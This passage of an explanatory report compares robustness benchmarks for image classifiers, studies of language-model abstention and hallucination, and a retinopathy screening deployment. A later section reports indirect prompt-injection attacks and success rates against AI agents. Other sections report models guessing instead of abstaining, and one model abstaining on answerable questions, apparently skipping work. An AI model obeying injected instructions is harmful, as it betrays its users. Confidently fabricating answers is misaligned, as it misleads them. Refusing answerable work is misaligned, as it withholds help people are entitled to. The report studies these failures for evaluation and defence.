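| PixMix | 92.9 | 85.4 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 99.7 | 74.3 |
| RegMixup | 93.3 | 82.2 | 14.8 | 69.4 | 90.0 | 69.9 |

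Adversarial training has by far the best result on attacked pictures and the worst on both kinds of unknown input. This may be because the trained classifier is less confident on clean pictures, so the threshold must be low to accept 95% of those it classifies correctly, and many unknown inputs exceed it.

PixMix improved both the detection of unknowns and accuracy on corrupted pictures, as AugMix did in OpenOOD, but gave almost no protection against attack. Before rejecting any inputs, the ordinary, PixMix and RegMixup networks all had closed-set accuracies between 94.1% and 94.7%, yet their results on novel classes differed by up to 19 points. Similarly accurate classifiers can therefore differ widely as detectors if they were trained differently, even though Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tend to be better detectors.

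The figures for unknowns look worse than those in most papers. The ordinary network's AUROC was between 89% and 96% on the three novel-class collections, but it handled only 74.6% of those pictures correctly. Spratling concludes that the usual metrics grossly overestimate performance in real use. A gap is expected because the two figures measure different things, but the lower one is closer to what an operator would see. The lower figure also depends heavily on the threshold. It fell to 39.0% when the network had to accept 99% of correctly classified clean pictures instead of 95%.

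PixMix had the best average under both thresholds and under all four rejection scores that Spratling tried. The rest of the ranking is less stable than he suggests. RegMixup beat ordinary training by 7 points with maximum softmax probability and by less than 1 point with maximum logit, but lost by 1.5 points with energy.

### Networks that resist attacks but accept static

The second experiment used published networks from near the top of the RobustBench rankings. These are four of those trained on CIFAR-10, with the DAR in percent:

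| Network trained to resist | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Novel class | Unrecognisable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions | 94.2 | 86.6 | 40.8 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 72.3 |
| Attacks limited in Euclidean length | 93.5 | 88.7 | 82.8 | 73.5 | 48.5 | 77.4 |
| Attacks with the 8-step limit (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 92.0 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 59.3 | 21.2 | 69.1 |
| Attacks with the 8-step limit (MeanSparse) | 92.1 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 60.1 | 22.4 | 69.5 |

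The two networks that performed best against attacks accepted nearly four fifths of the unrecognisable images and labelled them as objects. On CIFAR-100, the network that performed best against 8-step attacks was wrong on 94% of the unrecognisable images. An attacker could therefore use random noise instead of a carefully designed perturbation, and a camera with a failing sensor could record objects that aren't there without any attacker. Spratling suggests that much of the effort to improve adversarial training may have been wasted.

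That seems too harsh. Networks trained against attacks of limited Euclidean length did much better on unknowns, and the two adversarially trained ImageNet networks rejected 96% and 99% of unrecognisable images. Adversarial training therefore doesn't have to make a network accept static. The ImageNet networks still handled only about 46% of novel-class pictures correctly, about the same as the best of the ImageNet networks trained to resist corruptions. For a reserve, a missed raccoon dog is probably more worrying than static, which an engineer could filter out with a simple separate check.

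The network by Bartoldson and colleagues scores 86.4% in the adversarial column, but its robust accuracy is 73.7%. Part of the difference comes from including a second kind of attack, and part from counting a rejection as a success when the label would have been wrong. The developer's badger count is still low after such a rejection. AutoAttack is designed only to change the label. An attack designed to also keep the network's confidence above a threshold might lower these scores.

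### The average depends on the weights

An equal average gives pure noise one fifth of the weight, which is appropriate for hardly any real system. The next table shows the results of the five training methods recalculated with other weights. The second column leaves out unrecognisable images. The third uses weights for a hypothetical reserve where nobody tampers with the files and 60% of the pictures are clean, 30% are corrupted and 10% show unknown species.

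| Training | Five equal weights | Without unrecognisable images | Reserve without tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.0 | 63.1 | 87.7 |
| Random noise | 62.4 | 63.9 | 84.2 |
| Adversarial training | 59.5 | 71.0 | 80.4 |
| PixMix | 74.3 | 68.0 | 90.2 |
| RegMixup | 69.9 | 64.9 | 87.5 |

Removing one type of data moves adversarial training from last place to first, but it is last again in the reserve. If every picture is either clean or attacked, adversarial training is better than PixMix once attackers have altered more than about 10.5% of the pictures.

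Weighting the five types equally also brings back some of the problem the metric was meant to solve. Suppose a system accepts every known picture, rejects every unknown one and guesses among the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. It would score 1% on each of the three known types and 100% on the two unknown ones, an average of 40.6%, compared with 44.3% for the adversarially trained network in Spratling's first CIFAR-100 experiment. Reporting the five results separately would make it clear that the system was guessing the classes.

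The DAR also weights errors, counting a wrong name and an unnecessary rejection as equally bad. The rangers consider wrong names worse, so they should give those errors more weight.

### Nine qualities of 326 classifiers

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) used less varied tests on far more networks. They measured nine qualities of each of 326 published ImageNet classifiers, without further training.

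Four of the nine properties are close to those in this report: accuracy on clean images, on attacked images, on corrupted images, and on sketches, silhouettes and other restyled images. The other five are calibration error, how evenly accuracy and confidence are spread across classes, how little the network relies on the background, how much it relies on shape rather than texture, and its size. Hesse and colleagues left out detection of unknowns because the result depends on the detection method as well as the network.

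They also compared groups of networks that differ mainly in one respect, such as whether they used adversarial training. Each cell below gives the average without the change, then the average with it. The last three columns give accuracy as a percentage of the network's own clean accuracy.

| Change | Clean accuracy | Attacked | Corrupted | Restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82 → 74 | 12 → 52 | 66 → 62 | 60 → 63 |
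| Pretraining without labels, then full fine-tuning | 81 → 84 | 16 → 24 | 67 → 73 | 58 → 73 |
| Pretraining without labels, then a new last layer | 81 → 75 | 20 → 10 | 66 → 61 | 58 → 59 |
| Transformers trained on more ImageNet classes | 81 → 84 | 21 → 17 | 69 → 75 | 61 → 69 |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 81 → 81 | 11 → 20 | 62 → 69 | 54 → 62 |
| Image-text model used without labels | 81 → 74 | 18 → 10 | 62 → 60 | 56 → 100 |

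Pretraining without labels followed by full fine-tuning improved all four, and only calibration got worse, by an amount that could be due to chance. The two rows contain different networks, so they don't show how either method would affect the same network. They therefore don't refute Kumar and colleagues' finding that training only a new last layer is safer under distribution shift, although they seem to conflict with it.

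Image-text models such as CLIP were on average as accurate on restyled pictures as on photographs. Their pretraining data include many restyled pictures, but Hesse and colleagues note that these models also did better than others trained on similarly large collections. The image-text models' calibration error was nearly eight times that of the comparison group, so an engineer who plans to reject low-confidence inputs should check calibration first.

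Dividing accuracy on restyled pictures by clean accuracy can hide a loss. Adversarially trained networks kept 63% of their clean accuracy on restyled pictures, against 60% for ordinary networks, and Hesse and colleagues count this as an improvement. But the adversarially trained networks had a clean accuracy of 74%, against 82% for the ordinary ones, so they probably classified slightly fewer restyled pictures correctly (about 47% against 49%), and the ratio rose only because their clean accuracy had fallen by a larger proportion. The difference between 60% and 63% could also be due to chance.

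### Why a correlation can point the wrong way

Hesse and colleagues then ranked all 326 networks on each quality and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. More accurate networks tended to keep more of their accuracy under attack and on restyled pictures. They also tended to perform more evenly across classes, rely less on the background and be better calibrated. The researchers conclude that there are few trade-offs between these qualities.

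Adversarial training nevertheless lowered average accuracy by 8 points in their own comparison. Bunzel found that all 186 adversarially trained networks in RobustBench, which cover four kinds of attack, were less accurate on clean pictures than ordinary networks. The ten most robust networks in each ranking were 6 to 21 points less accurate than the best ordinary one.

Both results can hold because the positive correlation reflects differences in design, size and pretraining among the 326 networks, most of which had no adversarial training. Better choices of these can raise accuracy and also make a network somewhat harder to attack, as the second row of the table shows. Adversarial training, which an engineer might use to protect an already good network, has so far lowered accuracy. The correlation is therefore useful for choosing among existing networks, but it can't be used to predict how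 adversarial training will affect one of them.

Correlations also depend on which networks are in the collection. Across all 326 networks, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between resistance to attack and performance on corrupted or restyled pictures. Both correlations were positive among transformers alone and negative among convolutional networks. In a smaller collection assembled to resemble that of an earlier study, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.69.

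### When another attack changes the winner

To recommend a network, Hesse and colleagues combine the nine qualities into one score. For quality $i$, let $s_i$ be the network's result, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ the average and standard deviation over the collection without its extremes, and $w_i$ a weight that the user can change. The score is

$$\mathrm{QUBA}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i\,\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

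Calibration error and size count negatively. By default, the three kinds of robustness have a weight of 1/3 each, reliance on the object and on shape 1/2 each, and the other four qualities 1 each, so the weights sum to 6.

The best network by this score was EVA02-B/14, a transformer pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned. It reached 1.08, which means it was on average about one standard deviation better than the typical network. The top five all used unlabelled pictures or pretraining without labels. ResNet-50, still one of the most widely used networks, came 214th. Recalculating the averages and standard deviations from random samples of 100 networks hardly changed the ranking.

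The top five changed completely when AutoAttack replaced the two simple attacks. All five new leaders were adversarially trained, and their clean accuracies were 73% to 77%, compared with 85% to 88% for the old top five. Under AutoAttack, nearly every ordinary network gets almost no answers right, so the average result under attack is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03. One of the new leaders scored 0.73, which is 23 standard deviations above average. Even though this result has a weight of only 1/3 out of a total of 6, it adds about 1.3 points to the network's total of 1.45.

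Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that AutoAttack doesn't suit their benchmark, and add that users could change the weights. But the simple attacks may also be misleading. A recipe called A1, which trains for much longer, raised the share of accuracy kept under those attacks from 12% to 47%, close to the effect of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack that share rose only from 3% to 5%, so most of the apparent protection was probably due to the simple attacks being weak. The same recipe cut the share kept on corrupted pictures from 50% to 6%. That drop is so large for a network with normal clean accuracy that someone should check it independently.

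It would be safer to set a minimum for each quality that matters and then compare only the networks that meet every minimum. A reserve that expects tampering could require 50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Scoring 23 standard deviations above average would then give a network no further advantage in the comparison.

### Choosing between the designs

Spratling's comparison of five training methods better shows the effect of changing the training method, because the network and the data stay the same. It covers only one small network design and small images. The collection by Hesse and colleagues covers far more designs, but its networks differ in many ways at once. Even its matched groups combine networks that different teams trained with different recipes.

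Neither benchmark covers all five properties, and nor do the tests for Plex.

| Property | Plex | Spratling | Hesse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set accuracy | yes | yes | yes |
| Unknown detection | yes | yes | no |
| Adaptation from unlabelled inputs | no | no | no |
| Learning from few labels | yes | no | no |
| Adversarial insensitivity | no | yes | yes |

All three measure accuracy under covariate shift, but only for a fixed network. They can't show whether a method such as Tent makes a network accept more raccoon dogs, or whether fine-tuning on a few marten pictures makes it easier to attack. To find out, engineers would have to run the same tests on one network before and after each change.

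Spratling suggests using one network to reject unknown inputs and a second, adversarially robust network to classify the rest. With PixMix as the first network, this might combine the best results in his table. However, the developer could then attack the PixMix network instead of the robust one.

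## Language models that should say they do not know

The classifiers discussed so far choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model writes its answers as text, so the rangers could ask one how many cubs a badger usually has, whether the raccoon dog will return tomorrow, or what a visitor's report contains. The five properties have rough counterparts for language models.

| Property | Image classifier | Language model |
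|---|---|---|
| Closed-set accuracy | Right labels for known classes | Right answers to answerable questions |
| Unknown detection | Rejecting unknown classes | Abstaining on unanswerable questions |
| Adaptation under shift | Adjusting to fog or a new scanner | Coping with changed wording or facts |
| Learning from few labels | Training on a handful of pictures | Following a few examples in the prompt |
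| Adversarial insensitivity | Resisting small changes to a picture | Ignoring hostile instructions in a text |

The second row is the loosest match. Anyone can tell that a raccoon dog is unknown by checking the list of twenty species, but nobody has a list of what a language model knows. A model may be unable to answer a question because it never learned a fact, such as a particular birthday, or because nobody can know the answer yet, as with a future event. T5-Plex largely avoided this difficulty by sorting requests into a fixed set of types. The detection scores used for image classifiers are also harder to apply to language models, because a language model spreads its probability over many wordings of the same answer.

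### What AbstentionBench asks

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog after a vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The owner doesn't mention the dog's weight, so the model should ask for it instead of naming a dose.

The Meta team assembled 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no agreed answer, depend on opinion, or rest on a false premise, such as whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. Others have answers that may have changed since the model's training, lack a necessary detail, or leave the user's intention unclear. A model counts as abstaining if it says "I don't know", asks for clarification, or points out a false premise.

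For mathematics and science, the team took questions from existing tests and added copies with the background deleted. For instance, "A ranger saw 12 badgers on Monday and 5 on Tuesday. How many did she see in all?" would become "How many did she see in all?" A model that answers the second version with a number has made that number up.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each response abstains. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of a test sample. Its instructions include the label showing whether the question calls for abstention, which might sway its judgment. The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstains. Most models rarely abstained when they shouldn't have.

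The table gives averages over the datasets, in percent. The last two pairs each show a model before and after it was trained to write out long chains of reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 70 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 74 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 69 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 80 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 | 78 | 66 |
| The same after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81 | 46 |
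| Qwen2.5 | 75 | 71 |
| The same after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80 | 43 |

Making Llama 3.1 fifty times larger raised abstention recall by only 2 points. Recall varied far more between datasets, from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details.

### More accurate, less likely to abstain

In the two model pairs, reasoning training raised accuracy by 3 and 5 percentage points and lowered abstention recall by 20 and 28 points. The paper's headline average drop of 24% is therefore a drop of 24 percentage points. Relative to the models' starting recall, the drops were 30% and 39%.

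Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many questions are unanswerable. If a wrong answer is equally bad on answerable and unanswerable questions, s1.1 handles more questions correctly than Qwen2.5 when fewer than about 15% are unanswerable. For the Llama pair, the break-even point is about 13%. A benchmark with only answerable questions would show only the gain.

Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) had a similar effect. Accuracy improved, while abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. o1's recall on science questions rose from 63% at low reasoning effort to 78% at medium, then fell to 60% at high. Together with its high accuracy and average recall, this suggests that reasoning doesn't have to suppress abstention, although nobody outside OpenAI could compare o1 with the model it was built from.

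The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question, then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that such models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. So part of the problem seems to be how they turn doubt into a response.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers are responsible. They tested Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models, after each stage of its training. The final stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, lowered average recall from 53% to 51% in the small version and from 67% to 66% in the large one. These drops are consistent with their suspicion but far too small to explain losses of 20 points or more.

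Two studies support the main finding. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that seven reasoning models are worse at abstaining than their ordinary versions, and attributes the difference to reasoning training. The reasoning models' working was at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests models that plan a robot's actions from a picture and an instruction. In the GPT-5.4 family, models abstained less often when they reasoned more, and model size made little difference. The six main models abstained on 41.3% of instructions that mentioned a missing object, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to more than one object.

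### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that also covers ordinary models. A "hallucination" is a plausible false statement. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Their argument begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They relate this to a simpler task, telling valid statements from errors when half the examples are of each kind. If $\mathrm{err}_{iiv}$ is the error rate of a classifier built from the model's own probabilities, the model's rate of false statements satisfies

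$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{iiv}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, and $\delta$ measures poor calibration. If the classifier is wrong 20% of the time and both $|V|/|E|$ and $\delta$ are small, the model produces errors at least about 40% of the time. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. For a birthday, $|V|/|E|$ is also small, because there is one right date and 364 wrong ones.

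Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Reasoning can't supply a birthday the model never learned, but it can help with questions the model can work out. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted them reliably.

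After further training, a model can avoid these errors by abstaining. But most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

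Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$, state it in the question, and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering is worth more than abstaining when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0.$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p-pt-t+pt>0$, or $p>t$. At $t=0.75$, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores $0.8-0.6=0.2$ points on average, and one with a 70% chance scores $0.7-0.9=-0.2$.

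In an invented example, two models have the same knowledge. Given 100 questions, each model has a 95% chance of answering each of the first 60 correctly and a 25% chance on each of the other 40. The cautious model answers only the first 60 and, on average, gets 57 right and 3 wrong. The guessing model answers all 100 and, on average, gets 67 right and 33 wrong.

| Scoring | Cautious model | Guessing model |
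|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 57 | 67 |
| Wrong answers cost 1 point ($t=0.5$) | 54 | 34 |
| Wrong answers cost 3 points ($t=0.75$) | 48 | −32 |

Kalai and colleagues want the threshold added to the tests that developers already compete on, because one more test of hallucination would have little influence alongside all the others that reward guessing. A peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*. The proof shows how a model should act to maximise its score, but not how strongly benchmark scores have shaped the models now in use.

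### Training a model to abstain

The same rule can guide training. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model can stop at any point in its reasoning and abstain, for a fixed reward $r$. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, answering has the higher expected reward when $p>r$. Subtracting $r$ from all three rewards and dividing by $1-r$ gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-r/(1-r)$ for a wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with $t=r$. Engineers can therefore change how often the model abstains by changing $r$.

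*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for answering answerable questions correctly and, on unanswerable ones, for both abstaining and identifying the missing information. To earn the full reward on the question about the dog's dose, the model would have to identify the dog's weight as the missing information. The trained model, with only 3 billion parameters, became better at abstaining, competitive with much larger systems such as DeepSeek-R1, and still performed strongly on answerable questions. This is good evidence that the decline in abstention found in AbstentionBench comes from what training rewards and isn't a necessary result of learning to reason.

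### Wrong answers from current models

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with $t=0.5$. In the original results, the best model scored 4.8 and only three scored above zero.

Scores have since risen a great deal. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which was released in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but scores 46 because it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. That rate and Gemini 4 Carbon's score imply that it answered about 59% of the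 questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. The next table shows both models' results under the three scoring rules.

| Scoring | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong answers cost 1 point (published score) | 54 | 46 |
| Wrong answers cost 3 points | 45 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 would be well ahead on a leaderboard based on accuracy, but the rangers should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon because they would rather have a blank than a false entry. The last row is less certain than the others because a model told about the higher penalty might have answered fewer questions.

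Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right, including those where the model declined to answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. The rate is a poor guide on its own, because a model that declines every question would score 0%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as the best at 1%.

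### Abstaining too often

Some of the newest models decline to answer questions that have answers. *EarthRecord* (2026) asks models about satellite pictures and lets them answer "insufficient evidence" to any question. Four of its results, including GPT-6 Astra's, are below.

| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained when asked to recognise something |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4.2% of runs |
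| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% |

Ten of the models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs, which is far better than AbstentionBench's results would suggest, although offering the option to abstain each time makes the test easier. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did this without declining many other questions. GPT-6 Astra usually abstained on the recognition questions after only two tool calls, mostly without opening a picture, so its abstentions may reflect skipped work more than doubt about what the picture showed.

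*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) separates caution from the ability to notice a missing answer. It gives eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, then replaces the right option with a wrong one. With the right answer present, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, the Claude models 36.1% to 48.5%, and GPT-6 Astra 63.0%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. GPT-6 Astra had the largest increase, 11.1 points, to about 74%.

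GPT-6 Astra abstains on 74% of the unanswerable questions and 63% of the answerable ones, which in the terms used for image classifiers is weak separation. Its frequent abstention therefore doesn't show that it recognises which questions have no answer. Some of its abstentions on answerable questions may still be justified, because a model can be right to abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

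### Changed facts and examples in the prompt

Facts can change after a model's training ends. AbstentionBench includes the October and December 2024 versions of FreshQA, a set of questions about current affairs. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a question as unanswerable if its answer changed between the two versions, after the models' training data ended. On this dataset, models with higher accuracy tended to abstain less. This resembles covariate shift only loosely, because the right answer has changed while the question looks the same. A model with a search engine could look up the new answer, but Kalai and colleagues point out that scoring only right answers still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

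Rewording a question is closer to the foggy badger example, since the meaning stays the same. An unfamiliar version of a familiar question can mislead a model. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The natural measure would be the share of questions a model gets right in all of several wordings, much as robust accuracy requires the right label under every permitted change.

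A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt. The rangers could paste in three visitor reports, each followed by the species it describes, and then a fourth without a species, which the model would fill in. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause the distortion that fine-tuning does, but the rangers would have to include the examples in every new prompt. To show the model when to abstain, they could add a report of "something brown in the bushes", followed by "not enough detail".

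It's unclear how much such examples help. Kirichenko and colleagues added examples of abstention to the prompt of the model that judged responses, but this tested only whether the judge got better at recognising abstention, and it didn't. They also wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, which told the model to answer "I don't know" when evidence was lacking and to question false premises. This raised abstention recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without making them abstain much more often on answerable questions.

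### Instructions hidden in documents

A model that follows instructions in its prompt may also follow instructions in a document it is given. If the developer sends the rangers a visitor report with a hidden instruction to leave badgers out of their model's summary, that is an indirect prompt injection. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, it has no size limit, so there is no fixed set of changes that testers could cover or that a model could be proven to resist. Testers can only report how often the attacks they tried succeeded.

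How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the number of attempts and on what the model is connected to. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, and none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

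Later models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic's figures, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), compare several models on a benchmark built by the security company Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. With a single attempt, they succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases.

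Safeguards outside the model can matter more than the model itself. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards cut the success rate of hijacking attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser to 0.5%. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

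OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI used a form of adversarial training in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red writes malicious instructions and the model learns to ignore them while still completing the legitimate task. The test also used GPT-Red's attacks, so the figure may not apply to attackers who use different methods. As with image classifiers, a convincing test would include attacks designed for this defence.

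GPT-6 Astra is highly resistant to injections on OpenAI's test and also abstains unusually often in the satellite and Arctic tests. These results don't show that one causes the other, because different teams ran the tests and none compared the same model before and after the adversarial training.

At a failure rate of 0.21%, about 2 in 1,000 malicious reports would still succeed. The rangers can limit the damage by letting the model draft summaries but not change the badger log, and by checking its summaries against the original reports before basing decisions on them.

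## Eye-disease screening in clinics: what rejection and adaptation cost in use

A user can usually look elsewhere within minutes when a language model answers "I don't know", but a patient whose photograph a medical system declines to grade may have to take a day off work and travel to another clinic. This happened with Google's system for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can blind people with diabetes.

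To screen for diabetic retinopathy, a nurse photographs the back of each eye, and a specialist or a program grades the photograph. The grades, from least to most advanced, are none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Graders also look for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Studies usually call retinopathy sight-threatening if it is severe or proliferative, or if the patient has macular oedema.

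### How the system did on stored photographs

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes nurses who emailed several weeks' worth of normal-looking photographs at once and typically got results one to two weeks later. The process could take up to ten weeks, whereas Google's system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

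The system did very well in testing. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. It flagged 96.9% of the cases of moderate or worse retinopathy (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 95.6% of the other patients (its specificity).

However, the test excluded photographs too dark or blurred to grade. All 25,326 that it used were gradable, so it couldn't measure how often the system would have to reject a photograph in a clinic. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* reviewed 31 validation studies of such systems and found that most also excluded ungradable photographs. In the studies that kept them, the systems rejected more photographs than human graders did.

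### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Google's researchers visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months, where they interviewed nurses and watched them use the system. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs.

To keep its grades accurate, the system is designed not to grade photographs below a set standard of quality. A dark photograph of a diseased eye still has a correct grade, but the darkness makes it harder to find. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that blurs and dark areas might hide the features needed for a definite result. An experienced clinician may still be able to grade such a photograph by allowing for the local equipment.

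Under the study's original rules, every patient with an ungradable photograph had to see a specialist, usually at another clinic on another day. Nurses found this frustrating when they thought the eye looked healthy, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because an immediate referral could take time and money.

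A slow internet connection caused delays even for good photographs, because the system graded them on remote computers. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that she could screen only ten in the first two hours. A system that runs on the camera itself avoids these delays. Ophthalmology Times' *Offline smartphone AI accurately detects DR, glaucoma, and AMD in real-world study* describes one that doctors tested in Pune, India.

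Google's team then changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected photographs together with each patient's medical records and decided who needed to travel. The system still rejected the same photographs, but fewer patients had to travel because of a rejection.

The fieldwork in the Thai clinics recorded delays and frustration but didn't measure whether more or fewer patients kept their sight. The system also let nurses refer some patients immediately instead of after weeks of waiting. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the AI tool reduced the quality of care, although *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* cites the clinics as a case in which it did. The fieldwork does show that sensitivity measured on gradable photographs is a poor predictor of how the system will affect a clinic's daily work.

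### Later results from Thailand and India

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured the system's accuracy in live use on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 photographs, one per patient, after the system had screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. The paper also collected earlier results for the same system, some of which appear below.

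| Study | Condition to find | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, stored photographs | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| Thailand, two successive screenings | Sight-threatening disease | 95.0%, then 90.1% | 98.0%, then 97.9% |
| Thailand, live use, 2018–2020 | Sight-threatening disease | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| India, two groups of patients, 2019 | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 88.9% and 92.1% | 92.2% and 95.2% |
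| India, routine use, 2019–2023 | Sight-threatening disease | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The rows differ in what the system had to detect and which patients the researchers included, so small differences in their results mean little. Overall, accuracy remained good outside the laboratory. In the Thai study, the regional retina specialists who checked every photograph had a sensitivity of 84.8%, lower than the system's, at almost the same specificity.

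The Thai study excluded patients with other eye diseases that needed a specialist, but the Indian sample included them, such as patients with age-related macular degeneration and blocked blood vessels. These diseases are unknown classes to a system that grades only diabetic disease, so the Indian result is more reassuring about how the system handles unknown classes.

In India, the system still rejected 20.9% of the photographs when grading for retinopathy, while the human graders found only 13.1% ungradable. At least 351 of the 947 rejected photographs, or 37%, were therefore clear enough for people to grade. The system rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients, perhaps because cataracts and small pupils become more common with age.

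The main safety result also depends on what happens to rejected patients. The system marked for referral all 146 patients with severe or proliferative retinopathy whose photographs it graded, including four it graded as only moderate, which was still enough for a referral. The published percentages imply that it rejected the photographs of roughly another dozen such patients, who were referred only because the programme refers everyone whose photograph fails. Even with no misses among 146 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2%.

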